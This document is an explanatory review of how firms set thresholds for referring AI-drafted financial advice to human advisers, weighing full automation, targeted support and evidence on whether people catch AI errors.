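A second adviser would bring the cost down to £84,000, including both salaries. The new adviser could review the other 50 drafts at 0.85 and still have time for 50 at 0.93, which the threshold of 0.92 had excluded. Reviewing those now makes sense because the firm is paying the salary anyway, so the only extra cost is the adviser's own errors.

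Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise research on learning to defer for assuming that each referral has a fixed cost. When a team can handle only a limited number of cases an hour, every referral delays the cases behind it. They call the resulting cost the "shadow price" of capacity, and it rises as the queue grows. In their mathematical model, the best policy refers fewer cases when the queue is longer, which leads to some extra errors but shortens delays.

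In the model, the AI can also become less reliable, perhaps because the cases have changed since training, so that the same score means a higher risk of error. Fixing the AI can take hours or weeks, and until then the best policy is to refer more cases and let the queue lengthen. The need for reviewers is then greatest when too few are available. Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold can both keep the service safe and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. The remaining options are to accept fewer cases or add staff.

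*Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI drafts and reaches a similar result. As the queue grows, reviewers become choosier about what they check, and more drafts go out unread. That may be efficient for the firm, but two customers with identical pensions and scores can be treated differently because one applied in a busy week. For pension transfers, where a delay does little harm, letting the queue grow seems fairer than lowering the threshold.

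### Accept, refer or decline

Some decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The AI can then work from a single probability, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. A high probability supports approval and a low one supports refusal. The doubtful cases lie in between, so the firm needs both an upper and a lower threshold to separate them from the rest.

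If the two kinds of error are equally bad, Chow's rule sets the thresholds at equal distances from 0 and 1. With *t* at 0.2, the AI approves cases above 0.8, declines those below 0.2 and refers the rest. If *t* is more than 0.5, it refers nothing, because choosing the more likely option is wrong at most half the time.

However, different errors rarely cost the same. Suppose a defaulted loan costs a lender £5,000, turning away a good customer costs £1,000, and a referral costs £100, including the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. The AI should approve when the chance of default times £5,000 is less than £100, so when the probability of repayment is above 0.98. It should decline when the chance of repayment times £1,000 is less than £100, so when the probability of repayment is below 0.10.

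The £1,000 is the lender's lost profit. The applicant may lose a home or a business, and if the lender counted that as £5,000 too, the AI would decline only below 0.02. A lender could also set the lower threshold at zero, so the AI can approve applications but only a person can refuse them. Anyone who mainly wants a person to listen to applicants before refusing them could accept that arrangement, and it costs far less than having a person decide every case.

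The same asymmetry can apply to pension advice, since a customer can later reverse a decision to stay but can't recover a guarantee lost by merging. A firm might therefore automate "stay" at 0.90 but require at least 0.94 for "merge".

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out how to place two thresholds when the number of reviews is fixed. To get as many cases right as possible, reviewers should check the cases with probabilities nearest 0.5, where the AI is closest to guessing. Muric and Minton assume the scores are calibrated and reviewers never make mistakes, which makes every review look more valuable than it is.

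Muric and Minton also simulated batches of 10,000 cases with various spreads of scores. Extra reviews eventually brought little benefit, and the number of correct acceptances depended on the lower threshold but hardly at all on the upper one. The upper threshold still matters because it prevents wrong acceptances, which that measure doesn't count and which cost the lender above £5,000 each.

### Setting a threshold from past cases

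The formula works only if the AI's scores are true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when they aren't, and proposed using a separate threshold for each type of answer. A firm can also avoid relying on the scores as probabilities by choosing its threshold from held-out data, which are past cases that the developers kept out of the AI's training.

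The firm collects, say, 2,000 old requests and has experienced advisers decide the right recommendation for each without seeing the AI's. It then runs the AI on the same requests and ranks the drafts by score. For each possible threshold, the firm counts the errors among the drafts the AI would have sent out, adds the cost of those errors to the cost of the referrals, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. This works as long as higher scores generally go with fewer errors, even if drafts scored 0.92 aren't right 92% of the time.

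After launch, the firm will have an adviser's answer only for the cases it refers. Those are the doubtful ones, so they reveal little about how well the AI does on the rest. To check the threshold, advisers also need to review a random sample of the drafts that went straight to customers.

Some firms would rather set a maximum error rate than minimise cost, and the two aims can conflict. In the example, about 3.5% of the 850 automatic recommendations are wrong. To reduce that to 3%, the firm would have to refer another 100 drafts at 0.93, which would cost £2,000 more than it saves. That could still be worthwhile if a regulator or the firm's board requires the limit.

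Choosing the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate in the held-out data can fail to meet such a limit. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this method with samples of 200 simulated cases. With a limit of 5%, the error rate on new cases exceeded the limit in 49–73% of trials. The method tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, so it tends to choose one that passed by luck.

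### Guarantees on the error rate

Statisticians can correct for that luck. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with a 2017 method that finds a threshold at which the error rate stays below a chosen limit with, say, 90% confidence. As *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes it, the method starts with the strictest threshold and works downwards. At each threshold, it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors in the sample. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping this pessimistic estimate within the limit.

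Suppose the firm fixes one threshold in advance, and all 45 sampled drafts above it are right. An AI with a true error rate of 5% would produce this result slightly less than 10% of the time, so the firm can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 5%. If the firm instead treats each score in a sample of 200 as a possible threshold, any of the 200 could pass the test by luck. By Zhou and Wang's calculation, the firm then needs 149 drafts above the threshold, with no errors, to have the same confidence. A cruder method would need 1,520, which is impossible with a sample of 200.

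In the same simulations, the corrected methods met their guarantee, but sometimes only by automating almost no cases. When the AI was wrong on 10% of cases overall, the best method could automate about 55% of all cases under a 10% limit and less than 1% under a 5% limit. When the AI was wrong on 30%, the method couldn't automate any under either limit. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that such methods generally don't guarantee how many cases the AI will handle, so a firm could have a sound guarantee and still have to send nearly every case to its advisers.

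Newer methods give different guarantees. *LEC* (2025) sets the threshold so that expected errors stay within a total allowance, to which each accepted case in effect adds a fixed amount, such as 0.05 of an error. This controls the error rate only on average, so a particular firm's rate could still be higher. The method in Bai and Jin's *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) can limit any bounded measure of loss, not just the rate of wrong answers. A pension firm could use it to limit the share of a customer's savings that bad advice puts at risk, which would treat a missed pension guarantee as much worse than a slightly expensive fund.

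These guarantees work with any AI model, but they hold only if new cases resemble the old ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases, old and new together, carries no information. A firm breaks this condition if it tests its AI on policies from ten insurers and then starts accepting policies from an eleventh.

Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases, set thresholds using three and tested them on the other three. The two best methods should have exceeded their limit in at most 10% of trials, but did so in 9–30%. With real detectors of AI-generated images, the failures came from particular image generators. At one threshold, a detector wrongly accepted 0–2% of the fakes from the easiest generators and 23–30% from the hardest. When the new images included all three of the hardest generators, the method exceeded its limit every time.

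One precaution is to calculate a threshold for each known group and apply the strictest to everyone. That brought nearly all the overruns back within bounds, but in one comparison the share of cases the AI could handle fell from 62% to 2%. An advice firm would probably do better to refer every case from an unfamiliar insurer until there are enough to test, as referral by default would do. Bai and Jin also extend their method to cases that have changed over time.

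### Cases that go to a person whatever the score

A high confidence score doesn't show whether the customer understands the answer or asked the right question. Firms can therefore add triggers that refer a case to a person regardless of its score.

The firm in the FCA's October 2026 examples that keeps a live list of vulnerability signals uses one such trigger. Its chatbot might give a correct answer, with 98% confidence, about how a customer can withdraw £40,000, even though the customer has mentioned that a new online friend is waiting for the money. Because the list is live, staff can presumably add signals for new scams without retraining the AI.

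A list helps only if the AI recognises the signals in customers' own words. The FCA has warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without testing and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The trigger should also lead to real help, because the regulator considers it poor practice to exclude vulnerable customers by default, according to The Paypers.

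The signals have to be fairly specific. Mondaq's *AI, Vulnerability and Customer Outcomes* reports Payments Association research which found that 59% of UK adults meet the FCA's definition of vulnerability. A trigger that broad would refer about 590 of the firm's 1,000 customers, more than its advisers could handle. Referring only customers who show signs of needing help with this particular decision, such as confusion about what a guarantee is, would produce a much shorter queue.

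A customer's own request is the easiest trigger to recognise. In the same research, vulnerable customers were more than three times as likely to give up on a banking or payment task because a digital tool failed, and they wanted easier access to a person. A threshold can't help people who give up before there is a draft. Only 29% of financial organisations build routes to human support into their systems, according to a survey in Financial Reporter's *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*.

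Irreversible steps and large sums are different, because the cost of an error alone can't justify referring a draft at 0.98 to an adviser who is right 95% of the time. The case for these triggers is stronger if the adviser checks the AI's draft instead of starting afresh. If a check catches half of the AI's errors and adds none, it cuts the risk of error on such a draft from 2% to 1%, so a £60 check is worthwhile once an error costs more than £6,000. Such checks would be worth making on many pension transfers. They become worthwhile at lower sums if they catch more errors, but are never worthwhile if advisers approve confident drafts without checking them.

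Reviewing drafts that set off a trigger also leaves advisers less time for doubtful cases. Suppose 40 of the drafts at 0.98 set off a trigger in a month when the firm has one adviser and capacity for 100 reviews. The adviser would have to skip 40 of the drafts at 0.85, and the monthly cost would rise from £90,000 to £100,400. That figure leaves out the benefit of stopping scams and helping confused customers, which is why the firm has the triggers. To keep them and still review the doubtful drafts, the firm should hire the second adviser, which would bring the total down to £88,000.

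## The case for fully automated advice, tested on personal finance

Referral lets a firm manage with fewer advisers, but the number of advisers still limits how many customers it can serve. Supporters of full automation would remove advisers from individual cases. They argue that advice that depends on a person's working hours will never reach most of the people who need it, and that human advisers are often inconsistent or mistaken. They add that no firm can review every action when its software takes millions of them.

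### The people without an adviser

Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice and that savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If half of that money earned two percentage points more, savers would gain £3 billion a year. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% hold three-quarters or more of it in cash. Some will need the money soon, perhaps for a house deposit, but others may never have had anyone suggest an alternative.

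Human advisers would struggle to fill the gap. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. At the 50 cases a month assumed earlier, seeing each of them once a year would take more than 38,000 full-time advisers. If AI drafting let each adviser handle 150 cases a month, the number would fall below 13,000, and each consultation would cost £40, based on an adviser's monthly cost of £6,000. That is still too much for someone with £2,000 in a poor account, who would gain only £40 a year by switching to one that pays two percentage points more.

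Some people would accept advice without a human adviser. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the survey behind Mills's consumer findings, described hypothetical services to 5,026 UK adults in April 2026. It found that 36% would definitely or probably use an AI that only made recommendations, 30% would use one that acted but asked permission each time, and 20% would use one that acted alone within goals set in advance. The last figure is the source of Mills's claim that one in five adults are open to AI making decisions for them. It was 28% among people who had already used AI, so demand may grow with familiarity. But these are stated intentions, and 68% said they would not use the most autonomous version. Answers also varied by task. While 24% would let an AI manage their insurance by itself, only 16% would let it move money between their accounts.

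The argument about scale has some support at the Bank of England, where Breeden (2026) said in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". The speech was about agents that trade securities or shop, not about financial advice. An agent that keeps somebody's fridge full might make several purchases a week, and having to approve each one would defeat the purpose. Pension transfers are rare, and slow enough for a person to review. Breeden's argument therefore supports automating small, frequent payments much more than it supports removing the adviser from pension decisions. Breeden also did not suggest leaving agents unsupervised, and raised the possibility of "kill switches" that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

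### How good human advisers are

Critics of automated advice tend to compare it with a careful adviser who reads the original policy. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) used records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013 to study what advisers actually did. The records included the portfolios of 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers.

Financial advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients' money. This counts against the common explanation that advice is expensive because advisers recommend whatever pays them the most commission, since they would then be expected to invest their own money differently. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and preferred expensive funds whose managers pick investments. The funds in clients' portfolios charged an average of 2.36% a year, and those in the advisers'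 own charged 2.43%. After costs, both groups earned about three percentage points a year less than passive benchmarks, or about 1,660 Canadian dollars a year on the average client's account of 55,300 dollars. Advisers went on investing this way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade.

These advisers seem to have sincerely believed in their advice, so removing conflicts of interest may not be enough to improve it. The UK banned commissions in 2013, but a ban can't correct an honest mistake. Such mistakes are also a problem for the recommender arrangement. If an AI proposed a cheap index fund, an adviser with these beliefs might replace it with an expensive fund and think they had helped.

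The advice also depended heavily on which adviser a client had. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the adviser explained more of the variation in clients' investments than the clients' age, income, risk tolerance and financial knowledge did. To check whether advisers caused the differences, they studied clients who had to switch because their adviser died or retired. Clients of advisers whose own portfolios performed in the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of advisers in the top tenth.

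The study has limits as evidence for software. It compared clients' returns with a benchmark, not with what the same people would have earned alone, and some of them might have left everything in cash. It also measured only investment returns, which leaves out the benefit of an adviser sorting out a client's tax or noticing a valuable pension guarantee. The two firms' advisers could sell only mutual funds, so their record may not match that of a UK planner who charges a fee.

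### Three kinds of automated advice

People use "automated advice" to describe very different products. Some software recommends investments and leaves the client to decide. Other software manages a portfolio under a mandate, the client's standing permission to invest within agreed limits. Firms and journalists often call both kinds "robo-advisers". A general chatbot such as ChatGPT will also answer questions about pensions, although its maker didn't set it up as a financial adviser.

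| Product | Who decides on each investment | Who carries it out | UK customer's position if the advice is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending software | The client | The firm's systems, once the client approves | Can normally complain about a regulated firm |
| Managed portfolio | The software, within the mandate | The software | Can normally complain about a regulated firm |
| General chatbot | The user | The user | No formal route to recourse |

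When software makes the recommendations, the firm has fully automated its advice, but the client still makes the final choice. Only the managed portfolio removes both adviser and client from individual decisions.

The distinction between general-purpose AI and managed portfolios is becoming less clear. Mills points to two American investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, that let customers connect their own AI agents and have them trade according to set criteria. A general-purpose AI can then do much the same job as a managed portfolio, without a firm having designed it for that customer.

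### What one robo-adviser did for investors

Some of the best evidence on software that makes recommendations comes from India. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a tool that a brokerage launched for its clients in July 2015. The tool loaded a client's shares and used three years of price data to find a mix with a better balance of risk and return, which could include up to 15 other widely traded shares. The client could make all the trades with one click or ignore the proposal.

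The tool helped most when investors held shares in only one or two companies. After using it, these investors on average roughly doubled the number of companies they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Investors who already held shares in more than ten companies ended up with slightly fewer. They also traded more and paid more in fees, but their average returns did not improve.

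D'Acunto and colleagues also looked at three common bad habits, including the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. All three weakened among both kinds of investor, though none disappeared. Part of the improvement may be automatic, since the tool's proposed trades didn't follow these habits.

People who choose to use such a tool may have been about to change their investments anyway. To deal with this, the researchers used days when the brokerage had its human advisers phone clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who were called the same day but didn't pick up. The results were similar. The comparison isn't perfect, because clients who agree to try a tool over the phone may differ from those who would have answered and refused.

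The study supports the case for full automation by showing that software can give useful advice without an adviser judging each case. It is weaker evidence that such advice would reach a wide range of people. The users already had brokerage accounts, had more money invested than non-users, and in many cases heard about the tool from a human adviser. Even among users who held shares in only one or two companies, just 38% held shares in more companies afterwards.

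### What a person adds to automated advice

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank to test what a firm gains by keeping a person involved when software can produce the advice. They trained an AI on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen. Then 27 of the bank's advisers judged a selection of loans as possible investments, once without the AI's risk rating and once with it.

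In 30% of cases, the advisers disagreed with the AI's recommendation on whether to invest, even after seeing its rating. Their final advice was about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then tested the advice on customers in two branches, gave them money to invest in ten loans, and analysed the choices of 130 customers. They told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. On the loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers' final choices matched it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after allowing for other differences, the banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 15.5 percentage points.

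Customers who heard only about a banker followed the advice about as readily as those who heard about both a banker and an AI. This suggests that they weren't reasoning that the two together would be more accurate. A further online experiment pointed to emotional trust in the person as the reason. Following the advice generally helped customers in the branches, because it was right on seven of the ten loans. But the same trust would also make customers more likely to follow bad advice, and a banker who didn't make the advice more accurate would then do harm.

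Human advisers can also keep customers from leaving a service. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) studied a Vanguard service in which an algorithm managed clients' portfolios while human advisers explained the plan and answered questions. Vanguard assigned clients according to advisers' workloads, so the matches were largely random. In calm markets, clients were about 23% less likely to quit if their adviser had a good record of keeping clients. These advisers made the most difference when markets fell, when investors may be most tempted to leave. The study compared better advisers with worse ones, so it can't show how the service would have done without advisers. One of the five researchers worked at Vanguard.

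Removing the customer from the decision seems to add little. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes research in which savers received automated alerts suggesting changes to their investments and could follow or ignore them. Users of the service earned more than non-users, but adjusting every portfolio automatically would have done only slightly better than letting savers respond to the alerts.

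In the German and Vanguard studies, people were useful mainly because customers trusted them, acted on the advice and stayed with the service. An employee can provide that support without deciding what the advice should be. A firm could automate its recommendations and spend some of the savings on a well-staffed phone line. That would not satisfy people who want an adviser to catch the missed pension guarantee, but none of these studies tested whether an adviser would catch it.

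### How language models do as advisers

Older robo-advisers follow fixed investment formulas. Many people now seek advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can discuss almost anything but give less predictable answers. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write requests for help with spending, saving and investing. The researchers gave the usable requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year of their adult lives, through pay rises, job losses and market crashes.

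The advice would have improved on what most respondents were doing. Almost every simulated person had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly all invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and held a smaller share of their money in stocks as they aged past 45.

The model relied on crude rules for finer points. It favoured round numbers, told retired people to spend too little of their savings, and told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough money to avoid it. Results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the crude rules may already be less of a problem. The simulation left out insurance, housing and debt management, and it did not ask a model to find a guarantee in an old policy.

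*One Size Fits None* (2026) tested language models against a stricter standard, the suitability rules for financial advisers. These rules require advisers to consider both how much risk clients are willing to take and how much they can afford to take. For example, a client may enjoy risk but be unable to afford it because they need the money for care fees next year. The paper found that the models based their recommendations mainly on one fact about the client and largely ignored the rest. It concluded that current models were probably not suitable as financial advisers.

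That result fits with a study by Rumpf and colleagues, summarised by Choukhmane and colleagues, that compared ordinary people, professional advisers and language models. The models' recommendations responded far more strongly to a person's attitude to risk than the humans' did, but they also varied a good deal at random. Advice that follows a client's stated preference so closely can look well tailored while missing the reason the investment is unsuitable.

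The suitability test dates from April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since then. The models in the test also had to make a recommendation in a single step, so it did not show whether they would do better if they questioned the client first. A firm's own system could ask those questions and check each answer against the suitability rules before recommending anything. The test is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a chatbot's first answer than against automated advice in general.

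### Cost, reach and consistency

Low cost is the clearest advantage of full automation, but a cheap service may still miss the people who most need it. In the Yonder survey, 14% of people in households with incomes under £15,000 would use an AI that acted alone, compared with 25% of those on £100,000 or more. The survey also found that 42% of adults gave preferring to talk to a human as one of their main reasons for not using AI to manage money. Supporters can reply that the advice gap is partly due to price, so cheaper advice helps people who were put off by the price. They can also point out that people in financially vulnerable circumstances were keener than average, at 28%.

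Automation should also make advice more consistent. An investment formula can guarantee that two customers with the same facts get the same advice, but a language model can't. Choukhmane and colleagues took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man". GPT-5.2 recommended more equities when a request was labelled as a man's than when the same request was labelled as a woman's. The effect of the gender label accounted for about a third of the gap between the sexes in recommended holdings of diversified equity funds, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest. Labels for race made almost no difference.

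Human advisers also treat men and women differently, but the problem is at least easier to find in software. A firm can send its system the same request a thousand times with only the gender changed, but it can't have an adviser meet the same client twice without remembering the first meeting. The firm could then let the language model handle the conversation and use a fixed formula to choose the investments. But a formula doesn't change what customers choose to say, so much of the larger part of the gap would remain.

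### Personal circumstances and vulnerable clients

Advisers often object that software can use only what the customer tells it. One industry figure in Financial Planning Today's *FCA survey shows worrying misunderstandings about AI* makes this point and says that a good adviser asks about things the client hadn't thought relevant. The 58-year-old with two old pensions, for example, might never mention a guarantee because they don't know it exists.

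A well-designed system can also require the original policy for every pension and ask every customer about guarantees. The simulated lifetimes also suggest that missing information explains some of the poor advice. When the researchers replaced people's own requests with a structured one that set out their finances in detail, GPT-5.2 gave better advice on spending after a shock and relied less on crude rules. This favours a service that collects the facts before it advises over a chatbot that answers whatever someone types. Neither will reliably pick up a fact that the designers left off their list of questions, such as a customer's worry about a brother who keeps borrowing money.

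Vulnerable customers have more to lose from advice that misses such things, and some are already turning to AI. In the Yonder survey, nearly half of the small group who had looked for debt advice in the past year had used AI. Debt advisers told Mills they had to steer clients back to a safer course after they arrived with wrong information from general-purpose AI. Mills warns that false information can keep influencing people even after it has been corrected.

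However, vulnerable people don't always want a human adviser. Some put off asking for help with debt because they are ashamed, and 31% of AI users in the survey saw a benefit in not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person. An automated service could be the first help such people accept. It would still need to give them an easy way to reach a person, because someone who can't pay next week's rent may need more than a recommendation.

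### Conflicts of interest and repeated mistakes

The company that owns an automated adviser may earn commission, even though the software itself does not. A brokerage that charges trading fees makes more money if its robo-adviser encourages more trades, as the Indian tool did among investors who were already well diversified. Mills worries that the company controlling the AI customers use to search for and compare products could decide which ones they see and in what order. In the Yonder survey, 63% of people were very worried that AI would recommend whatever benefited companies.

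Supporters of automation answer that outsiders can test software for bias. A regulator could submit thousands of invented customers and see whether the system steers them towards its owner's funds, which would be much harder to do with thousands of advisers. This is a good answer if the regulator has access to the system and the power to act on what it finds, but it doesn't work for a general chatbot outside financial regulation. And as the Canadian advisers showed, an adviser with no hidden motive can still give expensive advice.

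Automation also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a firm advises 10,000 customers, and its AI gives 2% of them the same bad advice because it misreads one insurer's policies. If each of those 200 customers loses £30,000, the firm suddenly owes £6 million. Human advisers who were wrong 5% of the time would harm 500 customers, and losses of the same size would total £15 million. But their mistakes would vary and come to light slowly, if at all.

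The repeated mistake is easier to put right. After one customer complains, the firm can search its records for the same insurer and contact the other 199 customers affected. To find the advisers' 500 mistakes, it would have to reopen thousands of files. So for a firm that keeps good records and can afford the compensation, repetition isn't a decisive objection.

The objection is harder to answer when many firms use the same AI model. Mills warns that a fault in a widely used model could spread through the market. Breeden warns that trading agents that respond to the same events in the same way could worsen a market panic. Human advisers can also follow the crowd, as the Canadian advisers did with expensive funds, but they don't all act within the same second. No single firm can remove this risk, however well it checks its own system.

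### Who pays when the advice is wrong

A regulated firm that automates its advice still has to deal with complaints, but its records may make them easier to settle. The records can show what the customer told the system and what it recommended, whereas a dispute about a meeting may depend on two people's memories. The customer still has to realise that the advice was bad, which may take years if it led them to give up a pension guarantee.

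Someone who follows a general chatbot has no such protection, and many users don't know that. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. It found that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio and 29% for social media influencers. It also found that 44% wrongly believed financial information from AI was regulated, 32% mistakenly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong, and 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision only on what an AI produced. The FCA notes that a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, so users of two similar-looking apps can have very different rights.

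Experience with AI doesn't seem to correct the mistake. In the Yonder survey, people who used AI for personal finance were no more likely than adults overall to know that a general chatbot's advice comes with no formal recourse (39% compared with 40%). Of these users, 41% believed in a protection that doesn't exist, compared with 21% of all adults, many of whom said they didn't know.

Yonder/FCA also divided regular AI users by whether they trusted AI to admit when it didn't know something or to avoid misleading them. Of those who did, 51% would use an AI that managed their money by itself, compared with 21% of the more sceptical users. They were also about twice as likely to think they could complain if the advice went wrong, so the people most willing to hand over control often overestimate their protection.

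However, most people who had used AI when choosing a financial product compared its advice with other information (62% to 80%, depending on the product), and no more than a quarter said they had followed its suggestion. In the FCA's survey of younger investors, 73% knew that AI could be inaccurate. Checking helps customers with an interest rate, but it helps much less with a guarantee they have never heard of.

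### Targeted support as a middle course

Since 6 April 2026, banks, pension providers and other UK financial firms have been able to offer targeted support if the FCA has authorised them to. The firm suggests a course of action to a group of customers who have certain things in common. MoneyAge's *Targeted support applications to open from March 2026* explains that the suggestion doesn't rest on an in-depth assessment of each person. Penningtons' *Rethinking investor engagement* places targeted support between full advice and execution-only services, in which a firm just carries out the customer's instructions.

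For example, a bank might identify customers who have kept more than £20,000 in a low-interest account for two years, have no expensive debts and don't expect to need the money for at least five years. It could suggest that they consider investing part of it in a diversified fund. Staff would decide once who belonged in the group and what to suggest, and software could then find the matching customers and send the message. Nobody would judge whether the suggestion suited each individual customer. CMS's *Targeted support* predicts that the regime will appeal to technology firms that are building more automated services.

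This arrangement deals with some of the objections to full automation. The bank can examine one suggestion thoroughly before it reaches thousands of people, which is more practical than checking thousands of separate letters. Customers also have somewhere to complain, unlike users of a general chatbot. The FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, have published a joint statement on how they will handle complaints. According to CMS, the ombudsman can ask the FCA to interpret its rules if a case raises wider questions about them.

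Targeted support can't do everything an adviser does. A customer who fits the bank's group but expects to lose their job next month should probably keep the cash, and the bank may have no way of knowing about the job. Whether the 58-year-old should merge two pensions depends on the small print of one policy, so a suggestion written for a group would be no safer than the AI's mistaken draft. That customer needs individual advice, and a targeted service would help most by recognising this and sending them to someone who can provide it.

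*FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026* (Baxter, 2025) reports an estimate that at least 18 million people could use targeted support within a decade. For comparison, 23 million people are underserved. The estimate is a forecast from before the launch, and the FCA plans to review the regime within two years of its start.

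## Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

In a recommender arrangement, the adviser protects the 58-year-old with two old pensions only by rejecting the AI's draft when it is wrong and keeping it when it is right. Advisers can fail at either, so a firm has to measure both.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. An adviser shows automation bias if they sign the draft to merge while they have the original policy open at the page with the guarantee. Researchers also use the term for people who stop looking for evidence because the machine has already given an answer.

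Suppose an adviser reviews 100 drafts, and a panel of experts later establishes that 80 were right and 20 were wrong.

| AI's draft | Adviser accepts | Adviser rejects | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | 72 | 8 | Under-reliance: 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Wrong (20) | 12 | 8 | Over-reliance: 12 of 20, or 60% |

If the adviser replaces every rejected wrong draft with good advice and every rejected right draft with bad advice, customers receive 80 good recommendations. The AI alone would also have given them 80, so the firm has paid for 100 reviews without increasing the number of good recommendations.

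The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its drafts. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of these errors corrects 25 drafts, but wrongly rejecting 25 of the 950 correct drafts (2.6%) would cancel that gain.

The 60% in the table may also overstate the AI's influence, because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In an experiment with 69 physicians, *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that the physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, even when they saw no AI prediction. If advisers working without a draft would have got ten of the 20 hard pensions wrong, the draft accounts for only about two of the 12 errors. A firm can check this by having some advisers judge the same cases without the draft.

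### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

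The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination beat both, outperforming the people by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in a recommender arrangement.

In one set of experiments in the review, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the help of an AI that was right 73% of the time. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that was also 73% accurate, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

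Comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test, because researchers can see afterwards which performed better, while a firm has to choose beforehand. Still, a firm that keeps advisers in every decision to improve accuracy should expect them to beat the AI alone. In the earlier worked example, advisers were right 95% of the time and the AI about 93.5%. That firm is only just among the hopeful cases, and a slightly better AI would move it to the other group.

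Newer models haven't changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain. Because publication takes time, the experiments mostly describe models weaker than today's. If stronger models widen the AI's lead, the 2024 findings suggest that the loss from adding a person could grow.

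Results improved when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the argument for dividing the work, although the experiments that divided it may also have differed in other ways.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Many of these experiments used students or paid online workers, who may have less skill than professionals and less reason to be careful. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on records from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray, either alone or with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study judged their answers against those of five experienced specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

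The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the specialists' verdict. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their answers 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out a disease less accurate.

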